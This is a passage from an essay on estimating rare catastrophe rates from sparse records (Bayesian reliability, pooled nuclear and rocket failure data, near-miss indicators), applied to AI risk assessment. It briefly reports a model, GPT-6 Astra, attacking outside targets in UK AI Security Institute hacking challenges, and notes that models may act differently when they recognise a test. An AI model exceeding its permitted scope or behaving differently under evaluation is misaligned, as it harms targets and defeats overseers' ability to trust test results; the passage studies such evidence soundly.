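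The first assessor needs about 200 million fewer miles only because of the prior belief, so that belief needs evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify separately, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that a new language model has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. The method also can't support a claim stricter than ε, however far the cars drive, because the worst prior puts no probability below ε.

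A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) worked out the worst case for a prediction that software will handle its next m demands correctly. The prior they found differs from the one Zhao and colleagues used for a claim about the failure rate. An assessor therefore has to repeat the calculation for each claim instead of reusing one "safe" prior.

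### When more tests make us less confident

Every calculation so far assumes independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when an assessor has some doubt about this. In their model, x is the probability that the software fails a trial, and r is the probability that a failure is followed by another. The probability of n successes in a row is

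(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − r)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If r = x, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. If r = 1, every trial has the same result as the first, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − x however many trials there are. Software that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 trials would then have a 99.99% chance of passing ten million tests.

Salako and Zhao considered assessors who gave a 5% probability to this kind of positive correlation. As the clean record grew, the assessors' conservative confidence in the software rose at first, then fell towards zero. Even good software should eventually fail if the tests are independent, so the longer it goes without failing, the more seriously the assessor has to take the possibility that the tests are too easy or that the checker is missing failures.

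*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a second paper by Salako and Zhao (2022), finds an exception for software simple enough to have no faults. Perfect software would pass every test, so a clean record can't lower confidence that the software is perfect. Confidence still has an upper limit. If an assessor is initially 70% sure that a reactor protection system is perfect, and assigns a 5% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the worst-case confidence never exceeds about 93%. In some cases, a few isolated failures followed by a long run of successes leave the assessor more confident than a record with no failures would, because the failures show that the tests can detect faults.

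### What counts as one trial for an AI system

A developer could count responses, conversations, completed tasks or years of deployment. Salako and Zhao define an execution loosely, as any set of actions that we can regard as a unit of operation. Splitting the record into smaller units lowers the upper limit on the risk per unit but adds no evidence. Suppose a model has had a million conversations of ten responses each without a catastrophe. The rule of three gives a limit of 3 in a million per conversation, or 3 in ten million per response. Both limits imply at most three expected catastrophes in the next million conversations.

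The strength of the evidence from zero catastrophes depends on how many separate chances the model had to cause one. If a model would do serious damage only when it had access to a power grid, a million conversations about recipes would include no chances. Even among trials that look alike, differences in conditions can greatly change the model's behaviour. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, for example, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in far fewer runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. An average over such runs predicts future behaviour only if users keep giving the same mix of instructions.

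Copies of a model are also much more alike than different drivers are, because they share the same trained parameters. A weakness in one is normally a weakness in all. In the extreme case, we might count each generation of models as a single trial. Ten generations without a catastrophe would then give a 95% upper limit of 26% on the probability of catastrophe per generation. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar calculation for development methods. If we start with no idea how good a method is and it succeeds in all n uses, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes.

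The same history could therefore support an upper limit of 3 in a billion per conversation, if there had been a billion conversations, or 26% per generation, if there had been ten generations. The right number of trials is probably between ten and a billion, but a record with no events doesn't help us find it.

Testing can go much faster than real use if the dangerous occasions are rare in use but quick to simulate. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test took a tenth of a second, testing against their one-in-a-billion requirement would take over a million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. AI developers can also simulate rare occasions, although a model may behave differently if it recognises the test.

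Old trials are less informative after the system or its environment changes. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car moves to a new operating environment with fewer adverse scenarios, and the assessor starts out 80% confident that it is safe there. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new environment, the conservative confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it only to about 89.9%, where it levels off. An AI developer who retrains a model changes the system itself, and would need an argument that the new model is no more dangerous before carrying over any of the old record.

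### Catastrophes that leave no observers

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this can make us underestimate the risk of events such as large asteroid impacts. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe occurred in some past period, and Q the probability that observers survived it if it did. Given that observers exist today, the probability that their past contains a catastrophe is

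PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P = 50% and Q = 10%, this is about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from the frequency of catastrophes in their own past would therefore greatly underestimate it.

Critics object that our survival is itself evidence about the risk, but whether to count it is disputed. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in the period was either 50% or 1%, that we considered the two equally likely, and that a catastrophe would have had a 90% chance of killing everyone. If we count both our survival and the clean record as evidence, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 34%. If we take our survival as given and ask only how often survivors would have a clean record, it falls only to 48%.

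A standard example in favour of the first calculation is a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Defenders of the second calculation can answer that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas no people existed before the asteroid impacts that might have prevented our evolution. This answer works less well for AI, because people existed before the first AI models and could have said in advance what a clean record would show.

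The selection effect also depends on the catastrophe removing most observers. An AI-enabled attack that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9% of the world's population alive to know about it, so the absence of disasters of that size from the record is ordinary evidence. The effect matters mainly for human extinction, where even the usual upper limit may be too optimistic.

### Two groups with no events

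To validate an indicator we have to compare two groups. Let a be the rate of catastrophes among systems with bad readings, which have run for T₁ system-years, and let b be the rate among systems with good readings, which have run for T₂. If events are independent, the probability that neither group has a catastrophe is

exp(−aT₁) × exp(−bT₂) = exp(−aT₁ − bT₂)

This is the likelihood, the probability of the record we have for any given pair of rates. The rule of three limits a to about 3/T₁ and b to about 3/T₂. The indicator's predictive value, however, depends on the ratio R = a/b. Suppose that each group has run for 1,000 system-years:

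| Hypothesis | Rate with bad readings, per 10,000 years | Rate with good readings, per 10,000 years | R | Probability of no events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator works | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 89.6% |
| The indicator is useless | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | 89.6% |
| The indicator is backwards | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 89.6% |

All three hypotheses predict an average of 0.11 catastrophes in total, so a clean record is equally probable under each. For any value of R, we can choose rates low enough to make a clean record almost certain. More exposure would tighten the limits on a and b, but we could again pick lower rates with the same three ratios. The test in the opening section treated each event as a coin toss between the groups, so it has no data to use when there are no events.

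A Bayesian calculation can give high confidence in an indicator only because we have watched one group of systems for longer. Let a and b be the catastrophe rates for systems with bad and good readings, and let T₁ and T₂ be the times we have observed each group without a catastrophe. With independent flat priors on a and b, the posterior probability that a is larger than b is T₂ / (T₁ + T₂). If the systems with good readings have run nine times as long, we end up 90% confident that bad readings mean more danger. We would get the same 90% if someone had assigned the readings by lottery, because the longer observation time alone puts a tighter limit on that group's rate.

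Zero events can help us estimate R if we know one of the rates from another source. Suppose we knew that systems with good readings cause one catastrophe per 1,000 years. If the systems with bad readings then ran for 1,000 years without one, we could put upper limits of about 3 per 1,000 years on a and about 3 on R. This would be evidence against an indicator meant to identify a tenfold risk. It could not show that bad readings raise the risk, because a clean record among those systems can only lower our estimate of a. For AI catastrophes, nobody knows b either, unless they can estimate it from the records of similar enough systems.

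## Pooling sparse failure records across related systems

A hierarchical model estimates how often a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply partly from the plant's own record and partly from the records of other plants. Using only its own record, a plant that has run for thirty years without a loss would have an estimated rate of zero, even though it could still have one tomorrow. Adding up the records of all plants and giving every plant the same rate would ignore real differences, such as one plant standing on a stormy coast.

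### The gamma-Poisson model

The most common version for failure counts has two levels. Each system i has its own failure rate λᵢ, and the number of failures xᵢ that it has in Tᵢ years follows a Poisson distribution. The rates themselves come from a gamma distribution that all the systems share:

λᵢ ~ Gamma(α, β)

xᵢ ~ Poisson(λᵢTᵢ)

The average rate across systems is α/β, and α also determines how much the systems differ. When α is small, most systems have rates close to zero and a few have much higher ones. Littlewood and Strigini used the same two parameters to describe a prior for a single program, but here the analyst estimates them from the records of the whole group.

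Once we know α and β, we can estimate the rate of any one system as

(α + xᵢ) / (β + Tᵢ)

Suppose the shared distribution for a group of plants is Gamma(0.5, 100 years), which has an average of 0.005 failures a year. Two plants that have each run for 30 years then get these estimates:

| Record over 30 years | Rate from the plant's own record | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0 | 0.0038 |
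| One failure | 0.033 | 0.0115 |

The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the plant's own rate and the group's. The plant's own rate gets a weight of T/(β + T), which is 30/130, or 23%. After 300 years, the weight would be 75%.

Analysts often choose the values of α and β that make all the observed records most probable, a method called empirical Bayes. This works well when there are plenty of failures, but sparse records contain little information about how much the systems differ. With Gamma(0.5, 100 years), we would expect about 88 of 100 plants to have no failures in 30 years, 10 to have one and 2 to have more. If all 100 plants had the same rate of 0.005 per year, we would expect 86, 13 and 1. An analyst with real records could hardly distinguish these two cases, but the estimated rate for a plant with one failure is 0.0115 per year in the first and 0.005 in the second, where only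 chance separates that plant from the others.

Pooling lets us use one system's failures to estimate another's rate, but at least one system in the group must have failed. If none has, the best-fitting average rate is zero and the analyst has to supply a prior from elsewhere.

### Adding an indicator

We can test an indicator by using it to predict the logarithm of each system's rate:

log λᵢ = c + d × zᵢ + uᵢ

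Here zᵢ is the indicator's reading for system i, and uᵢ covers the differences between systems that the indicator doesn't explain. If z is 0 for a good reading and 1 for a bad one, then e^d is the ratio R of the bad group's rate to the good group's. If the indicator has predictive value, d is above zero.

With only a few events, the answer depends largely on how well we believed the indicator worked beforehand. Suppose that systems with good and bad readings have run for equally long, and that the indicator is either useless (R = 1) or bad readings mean ten times the risk (R = 10). Three catastrophes then occur, all in systems with bad readings. This is about six times as probable if the indicator works, because (10/11)³ is about six times (1/2)³. Someone who thought the indicator had a 50% chance of working should now raise that to 86%, while someone who started at 10% should rise only to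 40%. After nine catastrophes, all in systems with bad readings, both should be at least 96% confident. With no catastrophes, neither would have a reason to change their estimate.

The effect d can also differ between kinds of system, with each kind's value drawn from a shared distribution. If an indicator has predicted failures in five kinds of system, those results are then some evidence that it would also work in a sixth kind that has never failed. This evidence is stronger when the five effects are similar, but five effects give only a rough estimate of how much d varies between kinds.

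### Power losses, pumps and pipes

The Idaho National Laboratory pools failure records for the US nuclear regulator's risk models. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) estimates how often components fail and how often upsets called initiating events shut down a reactor. Most of its data came from 2006 to 2020.

In that period, US plants lost outside power 35 times in about 1,389 reactor-years of operation. The fitted distribution was Gamma(1.3, 52.8 years), with an average of 0.025 losses a year. The formula above gives an estimate of about 0.019 losses a year for a plant that had no losses in 15 years, and 0.034 for a plant that had one in the same time.

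The fitted distributions also indicate how alike the plants are. Emergency diesel generators failed to start 136 times in 61,363 attempts. Their estimated failure probability runs from 0.15% at the 5th percentile to 0.30% at the 95th, so other plants' generators are a good guide to a plant's own. Turbine-driven pumps failed 34 times in 15,530 hours of early running. Their estimated rates run from about 0.000005 to 0.01 failures an hour, a roughly 2,000-fold range, so the industry average is a much poorer guide to any one plant's pumps.

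For the rarest events, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Boiling water reactors had no feedwater line breaks in 989 reactor-years. Ma and colleagues used the common prior with α = ½ and β = 0, which gives 0.5/989, or about 0.0005 breaks per reactor-year. A flat prior, with α = 1, would have doubled the estimate.

The choice of prior made a larger difference for major coolant leaks in pressurised water reactors, where none occurred in about 1,097 reactor-years. The laboratory took its prior from an earlier study that drew on expert judgement, and estimated a frequency of about 0.000006 a year. The leak-free record lowered the earlier study's estimate by only about 2%. With the prior the laboratory used for feedwater lines, the same record would have given an estimate 78 times as high.

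The regulator, the NRC, also combines pooled counts into an indicator for the whole industry. It weights each type of initiating event by its importance to the risk of core damage and sets a threshold for reporting. The weights come from risk models, so counting the events correctly does not ensure that the weights are accurate.

### Core meltdowns before and after Fukushima

In March 2011 three reactors melted down at Fukushima. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, asked how much this should raise our estimate of the risk. Their data covered roughly 15,000 reactor-years and ten accidents since 1959 in which a reactor core at least partly melted, counting Fukushima as one. They estimated the accident rate with four models, first on data up to 2010 and then with 2011 added.

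| Model | Meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, 2010 | The same, 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 6.2 | 6.7 | up 8% |
| Constant rate with a gamma prior | 4.1 | 4.4 | up 8% |
| Rate with a time trend | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 times |
| Recent years count for more | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times |

The gamma prior was equivalent to one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, a figure from a US risk study published in 1990. A less confident prior, from the upper estimate of a 1975 study, was equivalent to one in 3,500 and raised the 2011 estimate from 4.4 to 6.0. The choice of prior mattered less than the nuclear industry's history. Half of the ten accidents happened before 1970, when there were few reactors. In the third model, the accident rate fell by about 11% a year, so a meltdown in 2011 was much more surprising than under a constant rate.

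The fourth model lets the rate change over time, so an accident ten years ago counts about 13% as much as one today. The abstract describes the resulting increase as tenfold, but the paper's estimates imply a 44-fold increase. For the 433 reactors the paper assumes, the 2011 rate implies 0.85 meltdowns a year. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that a large increase is justified because the accident exposed hazards that other plants may share, such as outdated assumptions about earthquakes and weak regulators. This is a reason to raise the estimate, but it hardly justifies expecting a meltdown almost every year.

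They also rejected the assumption that accident counts in different years are independent. But the fourth model had no separate time trend, so we cannot tell from the test whether one accident affects the chance of another or the rate fell as reactors improved.

The results also depend on what counts as an accident. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared three definitions in a later version of the study, *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (2014). Evidence against independence appeared as they included less serious accidents. A broad definition provides more data, but the added events are milder than the disasters we most want to predict. The two largest disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima, provide too little data on their own to test much.

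So the same people, analysing ten accidents, got estimates for 2011 that differ by a factor of about 60. Estimates from accident records and engineering models can differ even more. For a fleet of 400 reactors, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) calculated that past events imply a major accident every 25 years, while risk models imply one every 2,500 years.

### New rockets and old ones

Rockets fail often enough that we can compare predictions with results. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) report that new rockets have failed in early flights significantly more often than engineers' risk models predicted. The models typically described a mature rocket, after engineers had found and fixed many of its faults through testing and flights. Cross and Vesely therefore estimated the risk of early flights from historical flight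 data.

The Aerospace Corporation, which bases its predictions on more than 800 US and European launches, likewise finds that experience within a rocket family is one of the most important influences on reliability. In its guide to estimating launch failure probabilities, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells analysts to account for all of a vehicle's previous flights and for changes in its configuration. Pooling all flights of all rockets would hide the difference in reliability between a rocket's first launch and its fiftieth.

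Some Bayesian estimates don't pool records. *Space vehicle reliability assessment for selected medium space powers* (2025) applied first-level Bayesian estimation to 538 launches by France, India, Israel, Japan and South Korea. This method usually estimates the chance of success as (successes + 1)/(launches + 2), so a rocket that has never flown gets an estimate of 50% regardless of who built it. A hierarchical model could instead base that estimate on the first flights of earlier rockets. A new AI model is also more like a rocket on its first flight than one on its fiftieth, so the most relevant records would be those of other models soon after release.

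### When records can be pooled

Pooling assumes that the systems are exchangeable, meaning we have no reason in advance to expect a higher failure rate in one than in another. The true rates can still differ widely. If we know of a relevant difference, we can add it to the model as a predictor and assume exchangeability only among systems that are alike in that respect.

It is doubtful that the ten meltdowns meet this standard for pooling. They include an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in California, gas-cooled reactors in Scotland and France, and the water-cooled reactors at Fukushima. An engineer in 1959 could have named several reasons to expect these reactors to have different meltdown rates. A time trend accounts for some of these differences, but not all.

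In AI, a difference in instructions alone can make a pooled average misleading. GPT-6 Astra attempted the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges under two sets of instructions, one stricter than the other. Across both sets of runs, it attacked outside targets 6.2% of the time, which is about half its rate under the looser instructions and about 15 times its rate under the stricter ones.

Ma and colleagues tell analysts to check that a plant's own data are consistent with the industry distribution before using it as a prior. Under the example's Gamma(0.5, 100 years) prior, a plant has only a 0.4% chance of three or more failures in 30 years, so we should question whether a plant with three belongs in the group. We should be slower to question this if we picked the plant because it had the worst record of a hundred, since the chance that at least one of them would do that badly is about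 one in three.

The check is of little use for a plant with no failures. A clean record has an 88% chance under the shared distribution, and an even higher chance if the plant is much safer than the rest, so it cannot show that a safe plant is in the wrong group. It also cannot reliably identify a dangerous plant, because one with four times the average rate would still have a 55% chance of going 30 years without a failure.

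### Which AI systems to pool

For AI, we could pool failure records across model releases, developers or deployments. Releases are the obvious choice because developers already compare each new model with the last. But models from one developer share training data, methods and staff, and a new model may be a further-trained version of an old one, so ten such models provide less evidence about AI models in general than ten independent ones would.

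Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation between models that comes from what members of the same family have in common. If we use n models from one family to estimate the average for models in general, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, ten models carry the information of about 1.8. A hundred would carry the information of 1.98, and no number of models from that family could get us past 2. The 0.5 is only an illustration, since we cannot measure the correlation between catastrophe rates without catastrophes.

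The earlier upper limit of 26% on the probability of catastrophe per generation assumed ten independent generations without a catastrophe. If we treat them, as a rough approximation, as 1.8 independent generations, the limit rises to about 81%.

The same correlation can help if we care about only one family. When models in a family are alike, the older ones are good evidence about the developer's next model, though they should count for less as methods change. They are weaker evidence about a competitor's model. A hierarchical statistical model can represent both facts by giving each developer its own average and letting that developer's models vary around it.

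To estimate how much developers differ, however, we need several with failures on record, and there are few to choose from. The review of safety policies by Stelling and colleagues covered twelve companies, some of which may also share methods or hire each other's staff.

There are far more deployments than models. Thousands of companies might use the same model, some letting it only answer questions and others letting it run code or move money. By pooling their records, a developer could learn which permissions and uses lead to more failures, as long as those failures are common enough to count. But adding more customers would only help compare uses of that model, because the sample would still contain just one model.

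To estimate d, we need an indicator that varies between the units we pool. If the indicator measures the model, such as a score on a deception test, a thousand deployments of one model all have the same reading, so we would need many models with different readings and enough failures among them. If it measures the deployment, such as the share of the AI's actions that a person reviews, many deployments of one model could be enough, at least for that model.

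### The case for pooling

Defenders of pooling can answer that people borrow evidence from other systems anyway. A developer who says that a new model is probably safe because earlier ones caused no disaster is already pooling their records, but hasn't said how much weight each record gets. To fit a hierarchical model, the developer must state which systems belong together, how much they may differ and what prior to use. A critic can then change any of these choices and see how the result changes. The four estimates for Fukushima allow this kind of comparison.

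Critics can also test the model by fitting it to all but one of the systems and comparing its prediction for the omitted system with what happened there. This makes pooling a good method for failures that do occur. For catastrophes, the model's openness to criticism is still useful, but the test is weak, because almost any low rate correctly predicts that the omitted system had no catastrophe.

The laboratory's treatment of large leaks has the same strength and weakness. Leaks of more than 50 gallons a minute are so rare that no single type of component provides enough data for a good estimate. For external leaks from pumps, valves and tanks, Ma and colleagues therefore multiply the rate of small leaks by 0.07, a ratio from an earlier study. Anyone who thinks the ratio is too low can substitute another and recalculate the risk, but checking either ratio requires records of large leaks.

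## Do minor incidents predict major accidents? Evidence from industry and transport

The Idaho laboratory's method of estimating large leaks from small ones assumes that minor incidents and major accidents have the same causes, an old idea in industrial safety. If they do, safety managers can use frequent minor incidents to judge the risk of a disaster they have never had. Researchers have tested the idea in mines, chemical plants, cars and airlines. Some found more deaths where there were more minor incidents, and others found fewer deaths.

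### The common-cause hypothesis

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many people took this to mean that minor accidents are precursors to major ones. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who considered this a misreading.

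A ratio cannot show that two kinds of event have the same causes. A town might have a steady number of colds for every heart attack, but preventing the colds would not prevent the heart attacks.

To rank sites by risk from their incident reports, we have to make assumptions about how dangerous the incidents are and how many of them people report. Let c be the number of minor incidents that a site reports in a year, r the share of its incidents that it reports, and q the average number of major accidents per minor incident. The site then has c/r minor incidents a year, and its yearly rate of major accidents is

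M = q × c / r

If q/r is the same everywhere, a site with twice as many reports has twice the risk, and we can rank the sites without knowing q/r. But the ranking may be wrong if some sites report more diligently or have more dangerous kinds of incident.

Suppose a leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an explosion and a worker's fall has none. A plant with 90 falls and 10 leaks a year reports 100 incidents and has about a 1% chance of an explosion. A plant with 20 falls and 30 leaks reports half as many incidents but has about three times the risk.

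The hypothesis that minor incidents predict major accidents is therefore more plausible for one type of hazard at a time. *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) cites Linda Bellamy's analysis of 23,000 serious incidents. She concluded that frequent, less severe incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard.

### Injuries, leaks and roof falls

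In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Before the explosion, the refinery's rate of recordable injuries was a third of the industry average. In 2004 the rate improved so much that BP paid the whole workforce a bonus. Three people died at the site that year, two of them in accidents related to the refining process, but the official injury rate leaves out deaths.

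Hopkins explains the contrast by distinguishing personal safety from process safety. Most workplace injuries come from personal hazards such as falls and vehicles, so a low injury rate mainly shows that a company manages those well. Process hazards, such as escapes of flammable material, cause few injuries in a normal year but can kill many people at once. He notes that nobody in the airline industry would judge flight safety by how many employees had missed work through injury. Hopkins found the same contrast at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which had an excellent injury record but managed its major hazards poorly.

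BP did have a more relevant indicator. Its Texas City refinery counted losses of containment, such as spills, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. One refinery, examined because it had an explosion, can't show whether this count predicts explosions. To test that, we would need to know how many other refineries had a similar rise without an explosion. Texas City does support the narrower conclusion that a low injury rate is compatible with a high risk of disaster.

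American mines provide a much larger test. Mine operators must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events to the government, and Yorio and colleagues used these reports for 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. They tested whether the number of incidents at a mine in one year predicted at least one death there the next year, adjusting for the hours its employees worked. In 413 cases, a mine had at least one death in that following year. The table shows how much each extra incident multiplied the odds of this happening.

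| Incidents in the previous year | Odds ratio per incident | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 |
| Injuries without lost or restricted days | 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.07 |
| Injuries with lost or restricted days | 1.02 | 1.01 to 1.03 |
| Permanently disabling injuries | 1.13 | 0.83 to 1.54 |

These effects are small. An average mine had roughly a 1 in 430 chance of a death in a given year. Ten extra near misses would raise that to about 1 in 320, so most mines with many near misses would still have no death in the following year. Disabling injuries may predict deaths more strongly than other kinds of incident, but there were too few to estimate their effect precisely.

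The near misses in this study were also serious. They included roof falls, explosions, hoisting equipment failures and fires that burned for more than half an hour, all of which can kill miners. It makes sense that these events would predict deaths, because a roof fall that hits nobody has the same mechanism as one that hits someone.

The models did not include the type of mine, so part of the relationship may come from differences between types. Nearly half of the mines in the sample extracted sand and gravel, and 18% extracted coal. A gravel pit has no roof to fall, so a high count of roof falls may only show that a mine is underground. An inspector already knows which mines are underground and would want an indicator of which of those are dangerous.

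The results for injuries were less stable than those for near misses. Two of the same researchers had earlier studied an overlapping group of mines from 2000 to 2012. Near misses predicted deaths in that study too, but among injuries only the permanently disabling ones did, not the two less severe kinds.

### Near-crashes and crashes

Researchers can observe near misses on the road without relying on anyone to report them. In a naturalistic driving study, they fit people's cars with cameras and sensors and record ordinary driving for months. The 100-Car study did this for a year and recorded 69 crashes, along with about 760 near-crashes, in which someone had to brake or swerve hard to avoid a collision.

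*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) found that drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. Each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% higher crash rate, so by this model a driver with ten more near-crashes than another would crash about eight times as often. This relationship is far stronger than the one in mining, but the outcome was also much milder, since the study counted as a crash any contact with an object, at any speed, that measurably transferred or dissipated energy.

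Guo and colleagues considered it very difficult, if not impossible, to test directly whether crashes and near-crashes have the same causes, so they compared the circumstances instead. Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors, such as drowsiness or an icy road, and near-crashes had 2.14. No factor appeared only in crashes. The clearest difference was that drivers took evasive action in 66% of crashes and 95% of near-crashes. Some of this difference follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to take evasive action.

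The same data also contain evidence against simply adding up near-crashes of different types. Conflicts with the vehicle ahead led to 15 crashes and 376 near-crashes, or one crash for every 25 near-crashes, while single-vehicle conflicts led to 24 crashes and 49 near-crashes, or one for every two. This means q, in the notation above, was about twelve times as high for single-vehicle conflicts. A driver who often brakes late behind other cars could therefore have many more near-crashes than one who often loses control on bends, but fewer crashes.

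Guo and colleagues also used near-crashes to estimate how much risk factors such as drowsiness and distraction raise the chance of a crash. Adding near-crashes to the crash data made the estimates more precise but consistently lower. We would expect this if drowsy drivers both get into more dangerous situations and are less likely to escape them, since near-crash counts reflect only the first effect. The researchers therefore recommend treating the combined estimate as a lower bound.

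Research on how truck drivers' working hours affect safety often combines hard braking, swerves and other events into one measure. In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, Knipling criticizes this research and rejects the use of such events to study serious crashes. He argues that nobody has shown this mixture to be representative of crashes that injure or kill. Knipling and af Wählberg (2019) add that the causes of crashes vary by type and severity, so researchers should assume that causes differ unless evidence shows otherwise.

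*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* compares near-crashes with crashes and normal driving, and concludes that near-crashes can inform safety models for events of high and moderate severity. For trucks, *The association between crashes and safety-critical events* (2021) notes that earlier studies had not found a consistent relationship between the two. Knipling's objection seems strongest for deaths and for counts that mix event types, and weaker when researchers use near-crashes of one type to study crashes of the same type.

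### Extrapolating from close calls to collisions

A count treats all near misses alike, although some come much closer to a collision than others. Extreme value theory takes that closeness into account. Hydrologists use the theory to estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record from the heights of smaller floods. Traffic researchers can similarly use it to estimate how often collisions happen from how close road users come to colliding in near misses, which they call traffic conflicts.

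Researchers first choose a measure of closeness. One option is the time gap between the first road user leaving a spot and the second reaching it. A gap of two seconds is usually harmless, while a gap of zero is a collision. The researchers then film a junction, keep only the conflicts whose gap t is shorter than some threshold u, and record the shortfall y = u − t for each.

For a wide range of distributions, shortfalls beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

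P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of a shortfall, and ξ determines how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A collision happens when the shortfall reaches u, so with n conflicts a year the expected number of collisions is

n × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The appeal of this method is that researchers can estimate σ and ξ without observing a single collision. But the answer depends heavily on ξ. Suppose that a junction has 1,000 conflicts a year with a gap of less than one second, and that σ is 0.2 seconds:

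| Shape ξ | Expected collisions per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

If the researchers film for five weeks and see about 100 conflicts, the standard error of their estimate of ξ is about 0.1. They could hardly distinguish neighbouring rows of the table, although one row may predict seven times as many collisions as the next. Filming until they see 1,000 conflicts would reduce the standard error to about 0.03.

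More data will not help if collisions and close calls come from different distributions. A driver who is looking at a phone may never brake, and the close calls of attentive drivers contain little information about how often that happens. In the 100-Car study, drivers took no evasive action in a third of the crashes, which suggests the problem is serious. The time gap also does not measure how severe a collision would be. A gap of half a second counts the same at walking pace as on a motorway, so researchers who want to predict deaths need a separate model for severity.

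A less ambitious method is to estimate q as a function of the circumstances. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* does this with a regression that uses the context and details of each event to predict whether it ends in a crash or a near-crash. The predicted crash frequencies were reasonably close to the observed ones, but the test included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes. The method also needs some observed crashes, so it cannot estimate q for a kind of accident that has never happened.

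### More reports can mean more reporting

Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported accidents and incidents on US domestic flights doubled, while a passenger's risk of dying fell by two-thirds. Barnett (1997), in *Up Where We Belong*, used this contrast to question whether minor events are informative about air safety. Airlines may have reported incidents more diligently, which would have raised r and could have increased the number of reports even if the number of incidents did not rise.

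The mining study contains a similar pattern. Mines that had a death in the previous year reported 67% more near misses than other mines working the same hours. They also reported between 8% and 21% more injuries, depending on the type, but none of the differences in injuries was statistically significant. Yorio and colleagues suggest that a death makes workers and managers more aware of near misses and more willing to report them. Alternatively, mines with unstable roofs may have both more deaths and more near misses year after year. If greater awareness is the main reason, an inspector might think a mine was becoming more dangerous when its staff had started to pay more attention.

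Bias in the other direction may be more dangerous. Yorio and colleagues cite construction research in which pushing already low injury numbers close to zero made deaths more likely. One explanation is that workers under pressure to produce good figures keep quiet about risks. Yorio and colleagues also cite a study in which US states with high rates of workplace death tended to have low rates of nonfatal injury. Underreporting could produce this pattern, because an employer can hide a sprained wrist more easily than a death.

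Companies create such pressure when they reward people for low numbers. At Texas City, cost cutting determined 50% of most employees' bonuses, while safety, which BP measured by recordable injuries, determined 10%. Hopkins warns that once an indicator has consequences for people, they have an incentive to manage the indicator instead of the danger. AI developers might do the same with incident counts. Hopkins considers measures of safety activity, such as the number of people trained, especially vulnerable. A manager can train more people by shortening the course, without lying, whereas understating how often equipment fails requires some dishonesty.

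Hopkins therefore prefers to count failures of safety controls. For an alarm system, a company could record how many tests it completes on schedule, how many alarms fail a test, and how many fail when they are needed. The number of completed tests is the weakest measure, because a company can test every alarm on time and find that many don't work. An alarm that fails in use is the best evidence of danger, because one of the barriers against an accident has already failed. If such failures are too rare to give a meaningful rate, Hopkins recommends counting earlier events, but going back only as far as necessary to find events frequent enough to give one.

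### Too few deaths to test against

Airline data seem to contradict the common-cause hypothesis most directly. Barnett and Alexander Wang published the details in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They used data on major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996, and compared each airline's rate of nonfatal events with a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. They calculated that chance as

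Q = V / N

where N is the number of flights and V is the sum, over all flights, of the share of passengers killed. A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to V, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2.

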